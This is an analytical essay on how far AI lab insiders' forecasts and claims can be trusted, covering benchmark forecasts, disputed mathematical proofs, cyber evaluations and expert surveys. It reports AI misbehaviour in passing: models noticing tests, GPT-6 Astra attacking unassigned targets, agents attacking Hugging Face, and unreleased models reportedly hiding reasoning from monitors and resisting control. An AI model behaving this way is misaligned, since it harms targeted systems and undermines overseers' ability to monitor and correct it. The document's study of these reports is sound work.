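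Pachocki has since predicted that current methods of auditing a model's alignment will get worse and that models will get better at noticing when someone is testing them, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. If OpenAI published its expected rates before training its next model, outsiders could score its safety forecasts as precisely as its forecasts of loss.

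### How outsiders did

Outsiders have made mistakes about the same kinds of quantity, sometimes in the opposite direction:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, 2026 (LEAP's median expert) | 14% | At least 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (a forecasting survey) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

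The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute surveyed the LEAP panel in late 2025 about a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Experts and superforecasters in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

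The experts' forecast for programming was too low, but only by about three problems. A reader pointed out that the set contained just 15, so their 14% amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. Earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, although none had solved more than one.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, made the opposite mistake about coding tests. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, so he isn't a pure outsider. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the speed the scenario described. The project graded its own predictions, as OpenAI did, but published each one with its result. It also combined the scores in a fairly harsh way, since a plain average of all the predictions would have given 75%.

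The errors in *AI 2027* went in different directions. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, and the leading American labs were zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine in the scenario. The scenario also wasn't simply its authors' best guess. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they accepted a less likely story in exchange for more detail.

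Kokotajlo's earlier record also includes errors in both directions. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as remarkably accurate. But he expected American limits on chip exports in 2024, and they came in 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen.

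Redwood's author was right to doubt Amodei about code, but underestimated how soon AI would complete longer tasks. In late 2025, the author extended METR's trend and expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people about 16 hours half of the time. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May.

### Which way the errors lean

If bias explains insiders' views, their mistakes should mostly favour their own interests. In the best-known public forecasts, insiders expected AI to advance sooner than it did. Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI, also predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* judged this mostly false. Fast progress attracts investors and customers, so all these errors suit the people who made them.

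This evidence is limited in several ways. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date is seen to fail only if the event comes late or never happens. If OpenAI's intern had been ready in March 2026, people would have said that the company met its September deadline, even though it had underestimated its own progress. Bold predictions also get more attention, and nobody has collected the predictions by lab staff that proved too cautious, such as OpenAI's low expectations for ChatGPT.

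People outside the big labs can err in the same direction when they have something to promote. The same review lists Victor Taelin, a programmer who offered to bet up to 100k that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He was wrong, but the offer suggests he believed it. Enthusiasm for one's own project may therefore explain these errors just as well as dishonesty, and either is a bias to consider when deciding how much to trust a forecast.

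The errors also depended on what people were forecasting. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, which could be measured exactly and would be known within months. There was no agreed way to measure "the code", which made it easier to predict too much and to claim success afterwards.

A reader could try to correct for the tendency to predict dates that are too early. Amodei's forecast implied a wait of about 4.5 months, and Redwood's author thought the real wait would be 9 to 15 months, or two to three times as long. Stretching the wait for powerful AI by the same factor would move it from early 2027 to between 2029 and 2031. But this correction rests on one missed deadline, and AI progress has sped up since then, so it could easily be too large.

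### From next year's models to catastrophe

An insider with an excellent record of predicting capabilities would deserve more trust about timelines, but timelines are only one step in Carlsmith's risk estimate. If she convinced him that the systems he worries about will certainly be possible by 2070, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. It could rise further if the systems arrived too suddenly for anyone to respond, but her record on capabilities wouldn't show that she can predict how people would react.

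The same applies to outsiders who underestimated progress. When superforecasters and experts on the LEAP panel disagree, the superforecasters usually expect less from AI, and results on the hard programming problems suggest that even the experts expected too little. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about the next model, but a much weaker reason to doubt their low estimates of catastrophe, which in Carlsmith's project came from optimism about the later steps rather than doubts about the technology.

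People who expect slower AI progress aren't always less worried about catastrophe. The Redwood author who rejected Amodei's claim about code saw only a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, but about a 20% chance that misaligned AI would take over the world within ten years.

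## Claims resting on unpublished results, and how they checked out

AI lab insiders sometimes say that an existing model can do something remarkable or dangerous, but that outsiders can't see the evidence yet. These claims are harder to judge than forecasts, which anyone can score once their dates have passed. Insiders have made such claims since at least 2019, and outsiders have eventually been able to check many of them.

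### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text convincingly for several paragraphs. It released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and withholding the full model did attract far more attention than an ordinary research release would have. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. The full model, released that November, wrote as well as OpenAI had claimed, but OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This doesn't show that the warning was wrong, because OpenAI had only said that misuse was possible, and the slow release may have helped to prevent it.

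In November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters hadn't seen the letter. The discovery was Q*, which could reportedly solve only school-level mathematics at the time. The sources were anonymous, so their interests are hard to judge, but the story came out during a fight over who would run the company.

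Outsiders could judge the capability claim about ten months later, when OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model that grew out of this work. According to OpenAI, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its predecessor. The researchers were right that the method was important. It is still unresolved whether they were right about the danger. OpenAI rated o1's overall risk as only "medium", but the researchers may have been worried about later models that would use the same method.

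Altman made the boldest claims about GPT-5. In July 2025, he said on a podcast that the model had answered a question he couldn't, which made him feel useless, and he compared AI developers to the scientists of the Manhattan Project. At the launch on 7 August, he likened using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. He was selling a product, and this time millions of customers could check his claims the same day. Many found it disappointing, partly because the feature that chose between a fast and a slow version of the model broke down on the first day. METR, which had tested GPT-5 before its release, found that it roughly continued the existing trend. Altman's claims were partly confirmed, because the model was an improvement, but a much more ordinary one than he had suggested.

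OpenAI also took precautions in case GPT-5 could help a novice make biological weapons, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could. Good safeguards would make it hard for outsiders to find out whether it could.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

By 2026, outsiders could check a lab's claims about a model without waiting for its public release. In April, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. About a week later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, the institute reported that the newest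 models were ahead of its previous trend for cyber tasks.

These tests confirmed that the model was unusually capable, but no staff were defending the simulated network, so the tests didn't show how much damage the model could do to a well-protected company. It is also unclear whether restricting the model served Anthropic's interests, because doing so lost it sales but gave banks and governments a reason to want its help with defence.

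OpenAI first warned on 7 August that it couldn't rule out GPT-6 Astra reaching Critical, the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk. On 1 September, it said Astra had reached that level. The UK institute reported on a pre-release version of Astra on 28 September. With some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, Astra completed attacks on simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

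This only partly confirms OpenAI's rating, because a simulation can't show whether Astra could break into well-defended real systems. But the simulation does show how readily the model attacks without being asked, which the rating doesn't cover. By then the question wasn't just theoretical, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The clearest confirmation of a capability claim came from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. He and Anthropic both had an obvious interest in the claim. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found the proof late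 on 15 November, then asked Amodei whether he could announce it so close to the company's stock market debut.

Nobody had to trust either of them, because Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

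One day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, said they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, and experts had carefully vetted the wording.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same output.
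3. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several independent proof checkers accepted every step.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports that he independently searched all 175,187 files for hidden assumptions and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic published a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

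The proof is still very difficult for people to understand. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on 13 intermediate claims that it doesn't prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The prize is therefore undecided, but there is very little doubt left that the proof is correct.

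Outsiders had not expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. For five days in November, a few people at Anthropic had good reason to think both estimates were wrong.

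### Where OpenAI's proofs needed more than a computer

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to check that it proves what the company announced. This caused trouble in October, when OpenAI said that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had never shown that it is mathematically sound. Doing so is half of another Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts, remains unsolved.

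OpenAI gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. On 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, they said they were satisfied, although they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to support its claim. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited earlier work.

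The mathematician Peter Woit still thinks the claim is misleading. He points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes the weak kind of existence proof OpenAI produced, unless it comes with further results about the theory's properties. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote that description, and neither seems to think the proof is worthless. Jaffe is on the committee that approved it, and Witten called it a "very important milestone", but this doesn't answer Woit's point about the prize.

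OpenAI also claimed to have constructed a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles and forces. The committee released that material on 25 November without endorsing it. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. The narrower Yang–Mills claim has been partly confirmed, but the broader one is unresolved and looks doubtful.

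OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, reports that an internal model proved that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. The company released both a written paper and a Lean proof, but four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two didn't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the main claim was true, but people who relied on the paper were studying the wrong argument.

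OpenAI's largest release was its least consistent. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. It withdrew three the next day because a wrong sign in one invalidated an argument and the two papers that built on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another 14. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

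Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only the errors that people had time to find. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

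### How the models found the proofs

Even a perfect proof doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. OpenAI said nearly all of the 722 manuscripts came from giving one agent a single prompt. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, said people should treat this as unverified until they can run the model themselves. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but nobody can tell from the Lean code who had which idea.

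Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent months on the Navier–Stokes problem, said that OpenAI's proof drew on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, though The Week's *Proof* repeats a critic's question about whether the company would be able to tell if it had. On 20 November, the two announced a stronger result of their own.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had strong reasons to exaggerate what their models did. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes their mathematical results as an unusual form of marketing. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars of computing on the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Errors in OpenAI's announcements usually made its work look more complete or more original than it was, as the bias explanation predicts. But the companies' most important claims have mostly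 survived checking by people with strong reasons to find mistakes.

### The Axios report of 24 November

In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

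Neither company denied this in its reply to Axios. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even when doing so was costly. As an example, it said it had delayed a recent model's pretraining to improve security. Both replies are consistent with the sources' account, but also with a less alarming one in which the companies had found ordinary problems and expected to fix them.

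Neither Axios nor its sources published any transcripts or measurements, so outsiders don't know which models the sources meant, how often the models got out of control, or what the companies had done to prevent it. METR had judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low, but the sources may have been talking about newer ones.

It's also hard to tell how many of Mills's sources were independent witnesses. Some were outside the two companies and may have been repeating what insiders told them. Colleagues may also have relied on the same few test results, though it helps that the sources came from two companies. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that people he knew at the labs had begun to change their attitudes in June, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. That is consistent with Mills's report, but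 some of those people could also be among Mills's sources.

IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time on the morning the report came out, but they could have fallen for other reasons. If the warning did lower the price, any source who owned shares spoke against their own financial interest. But anonymity protected the sources' jobs, so they sacrificed less by speaking out than they would have by resigning.

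Companies could respond by keeping their best models internal and giving outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. According to Business Today's summary of the Axios report, researchers think even internal testing and use carry risks. If so, a company that followed its employees' advice not to release a model could still be in danger from it.

### Capability claims and danger claims

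Most of these cases involve a claim about what a model can do, and several also involve a claim about the harm it could cause. The two kinds of claim have fared differently.

| Case | Capability claim | Danger claim | Time until outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Confirmed | Not borne out | Nine months for the full model |
| Q* and o1 | Partly confirmed | Unresolved | About ten months |
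| GPT-5 | Partly confirmed | Unresolved | Same day |
| Mythos Preview | Confirmed in simulation | Unresolved | About a week |
| GPT-6 Astra | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed, in simulation | About seven weeks |
| Navier–Stokes | Confirmed, with a mismatched paper | None | Four weeks |
| The 722 manuscripts | Partly confirmed | None | One day for the first errors |
| Yang–Mills | Partly confirmed, still disputed | None | 15 days |
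| Riemann Hypothesis | Confirmed | None | One day |
| Axios report | Partly confirmed, by the proofs | Unresolved | No check yet |

Every capability claim has held up at least in part. Of the six danger claims, one is partly confirmed, one did not hold up and four are unresolved. Danger is much harder to check than capability, so these results don't mean that insiders are worse at judging it.

A company can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it, and outsiders with a large enough computer can check the proof. To check a claim that a model is difficult to control, outsiders need the model itself or at least detailed records of its behaviour. The company may have good reasons to withhold both, and those reasons get stronger the more dangerous the model is.

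Precautions also make danger claims harder to test. Suppose a lab says criminals could do enormous damage with its model, then withholds it. If there is no damage, either the lab was right and its precaution worked, or the model was never very dangerous. The lab could find out which by releasing the model, but that would be reckless if it believed its own warning.

Outsiders can still test parts of a danger claim. The UK institute's work on Astra shows that they can measure how often a model attacks something it was told to leave alone, without putting any real company at risk. They can then compare that rate with an older model's, or with the same model's after the lab has tried to fix the problem. Such a test can't measure how much damage the attacks would cause in the real world.

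The confirmed proofs are some evidence for the Axios sources, who also said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. People who were right about that probably had access to the models or knew someone who did. But an employee can know how good a model is at mathematics and still be wrong about whether anyone can control it.

People also disagree about how strongly the proofs indicate danger. Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky regards a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as the warning sign people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. The article points out that AI may be superb at mathematics and code but struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding. To take power from humanity, a system would need to persuade people, run organisations and cope with surprises, and nobody can check those abilities in Lean. Still, the proofs show that progress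 in at least one field was faster than many experts expected, which is a reason to be less confident that the other abilities are far away.

### Why these cases aren't a fair sample

People remember claims that turned out to be strikingly right or badly wrong. GPT-2 is famous partly because OpenAI's warning about it soon looked excessive. If an engineer told her colleagues in 2022 that a model was dangerous, and nothing happened, outsiders probably never heard about it. They would also be unlikely to hear about an engineer who wrongly thought a model was safe if her colleagues found the problem before release.

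Companies also choose which claims to make in public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, roughly 11 for each published group of results. Someone who saw only the successes would think the model much more reliable than it was. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

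Almost all the cases here are boasts or warnings, because journalists rarely report that an insider is calm. Reassuring claims can be wrong too. Anthropic, for example, publicly understated how much its own research had sped up.

The ten cases aren't independent. All of them involve OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and five date from September to November 2026. Four of those five are about mathematics, where claims are unusually easy to check. The success of capability claims so far is therefore a reason to take the next one seriously, but it can't give us a success rate for insiders in general. For warnings of danger, we don't have even the kind of rough count that OpenAI gave of its attempts at mathematics. Nobody outside the labs knows how many unreleased models have frightened their testers, or how many of those models later proved harmless.

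## Whether outsiders come to agree once internal results are published

If insiders' views on risk rest on private evidence, outsiders should move towards those views once a lab publishes the evidence, whether it is alarming or reassuring. The two groups should keep disagreeing if insiders' views come from their shares, jobs or friendships instead.

A proper test would survey both groups before and after a lab published something important. Suppose insiders put the risk at 20% and outsiders at 5%, and a year after publication the figures are 15% and 8%. In log-odds, the gap has fallen from 1.56 to 0.71. But part of that drop came from insiders lowering their estimate, and the change in outsiders' views closed only about a third of the original gap. If outsiders who never read the evidence also went from 5% to 6%, ordinary news probably explains part of the change in outsiders' views, and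 the evidence closed only about a fifth of the original gap.

No known survey has measured whether outsiders come to agree with insiders once internal results are published. The closest substitutes are a tournament in which forecasters argued with each other for months, and a panel that answered the same question twice.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people who disagree about threats to humanity can persuade each other. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that experts would bring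 knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, cash prizes would give everyone a reason to be honest, and the two groups' forecasts would converge.

The experts and superforecasters did not come to agree. The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a short period, the figures were 20% and 9%. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these numbers in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says the superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, or the experts may be biased towards seeing danger.

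Most of the experts were outsiders, so their disagreement with the superforecasters shows little about the effect of lab access, but it is a useful baseline. Unpublished lab results can't have played much part in the tournament, and everyone had a reason to listen, yet the two groups still disagreed after months of sharing their arguments. So if insiders and outsiders still disagree after a lab publishes its results, that is only weak evidence that insiders are biased.

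### Which group was more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four questions about AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
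| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so by less. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, also underestimated how soon AI would succeed at the Olympiad. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI reached that standard more than a decade earlier than they forecast in 2021.

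The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better, but some of their success could also have come from enthusiasm for their own subject that turned out to be justified. Experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

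Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views deserved more trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly given high estimates of existential risk, or mostly low ones, everyone else would have had a reason to move towards them. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

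### Why more discussion didn't help

Karger saw very little convergence in the institute's later adversarial collaboration, which gave 22 worried and sceptical participants much more time to argue than the earlier forecasters had. At the start, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end.

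The two groups agreed on more than their numbers suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within the next 1,000 years, such as the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. So the sceptics also thought AI could do serious harm, but mostly expected the harm to take much longer to arrive.

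Karger suspects that part of the disagreement isn't about AI. In the original tournament, people who worried about one threat tended to worry about the others, perhaps because they thought the world was fragile or doubted that governments would respond well. Those views might not change even if a lab published all its test results.

Both groups would have become more worried, though, if an independent body such as METR had concluded that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

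That rise would multiply the sceptics' odds by ten, which is a large response to one piece of evidence. If the worried group stays at 25%, the rise closes about 40% of the gap between the groups in log-odds, but less than 4% of it in percentage points. A survey that measured agreement only in percentage points would miss most of this convergence.

### How the LEAP panel changed its mind

The eighth wave of LEAP, the institute's monthly forecasting panel, offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. In summer 2025 the institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. In April and May 2026 it asked again. The Forecasting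 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average level that people who answered both times expected:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, closing more than half the gap between them. The public hardly moved, so it fell further behind both. This is roughly what we'd expect if evidence was persuading the people who followed it most closely. But about three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

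The comparison is seriously limited because it measures AI's importance rather than its danger, and a technology as important as agriculture could be wonderful. Another serious limit is that the institute reported the experts as a single group, so the figures don't show whether only the academics moved, towards the panel's few frontier lab staff, or the lab staff moved too.

The panel had no earlier answers to compare with its forecasts of when AGI would arrive. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047. After accounting for the chance that panellists don't agree before 2100, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of agreement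 by 2039 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

Anthropic had told the White House to expect powerful AI by early 2027, so the panel's forecast was still decades later than those of the most confident insiders. Different definitions explain some of this gap. To count as AGI under the panel's definition, AI has to beat 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as a person. AI could overtake most scientists years before it met that definition if it still fell short in a single occupation, such as novelist.

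The question is also about other panellists' views, like the earlier LEAP question that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised. The newer question is clearer, but a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the other panellists will take five years to admit it has arrived should still answer 2045.

AI researchers had given a similar date in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the median estimate was a 50% chance by 2047, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The two surveys defined the milestone differently and questioned different people, so the similar dates can't show that opinion stayed the same.

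### A result that arrived during the survey

An important result came out during the eighth wave. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that any model could complete with 80% success took a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long they would be by the end of 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours.

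In less than three weeks, the published record rose by almost 90% of the increase the experts had expected over eight months, measured in doublings. Anyone who had seen METR's result early could have made a much better forecast than the panel.

The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert expected tasks of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the 80% horizon tripled every year, as METR's 50% measure did before 2024, it would go from three hours to eight in about ten months. At the faster recent rate, it would take about five months. Either way, it could reach eight hours by spring 2027.

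This is good evidence that unpublished results can improve forecasts of capabilities. Whether they would also change people's views on danger depends on how closely forecasters connect danger with capabilities. In the ninth wave, which ran from May to June, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow and a 10% chance if it was rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the gap was proportionally wider, at 0.08% against 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

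Suppose a panellist accepts the estimates of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks the two are equally likely. Her estimate for 2100 is then 6%. If a lab published results that convinced her progress would be rapid, she should raise it to 10%, even if she learned nothing about whether the lab's models are safe. She would still be far below Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50%.

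In their written comments, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and societies have less time to adapt. But some panelists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Small disasters may therefore alarm the public while making these forecasters less worried about extinction.

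Superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk in the earlier tournament, but they rated a smaller AI disaster as more likely than experts did. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

### Disclosures that people read differently

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a nearly ideal case of publication settling a question about AI capability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that when LEAP launched, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge's proof settled that question within a day of its publication, but people still disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

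The attack on Hugging Face was closer to a direct test of danger, because AI agents did real harm without anyone asking them to. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on it in August 2026, so outsiders no longer had to rely on OpenAI's account alone. LEAP can't show whether these reports changed anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP's tenth wave closed on 7 July, shortly before the attack, and asked about AI's benefits, such as longer lives and economic growth.

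The cruxes from the adversarial collaboration suggest how the two sides might have read the reports. A worried reader could see the attack as a step towards models that acquire resources and evade shutdown. A sceptic could accept every detail and point out that OpenAI was able to shut down part of its training system afterwards. She had said her estimate would rise tenfold if an independent investigation found that models could copy themselves and avoid deactivation, and a break-in alone doesn't meet that condition. If both sides had written down beforehand how they would respond to such an attack, neither could explain it away as easily.

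Forecasters also drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. In LEAP's ninth wave, some panellists took it as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict a release soon. Others thought it made government action less likely, because companies were already restraining themselves. Both groups knew about the decision, and they could disagree about what it implied even if both believed Anthropic was sincere.

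Measurements of AI's role in research are just as open to interpretation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Suppose such an index stands at 25%. If Claude almost instantly does a quarter of the work people used to do, and the rest takes as long as before, research goes about 1.33 times as fast. If Claude instead does extra work that people would have skipped, their original projects may not go any faster. Research could speed up by more than a third if Claude also helps people with the work they still lead. The index is 25% in all three cases, so someone can accept the figure and still think it means very little.

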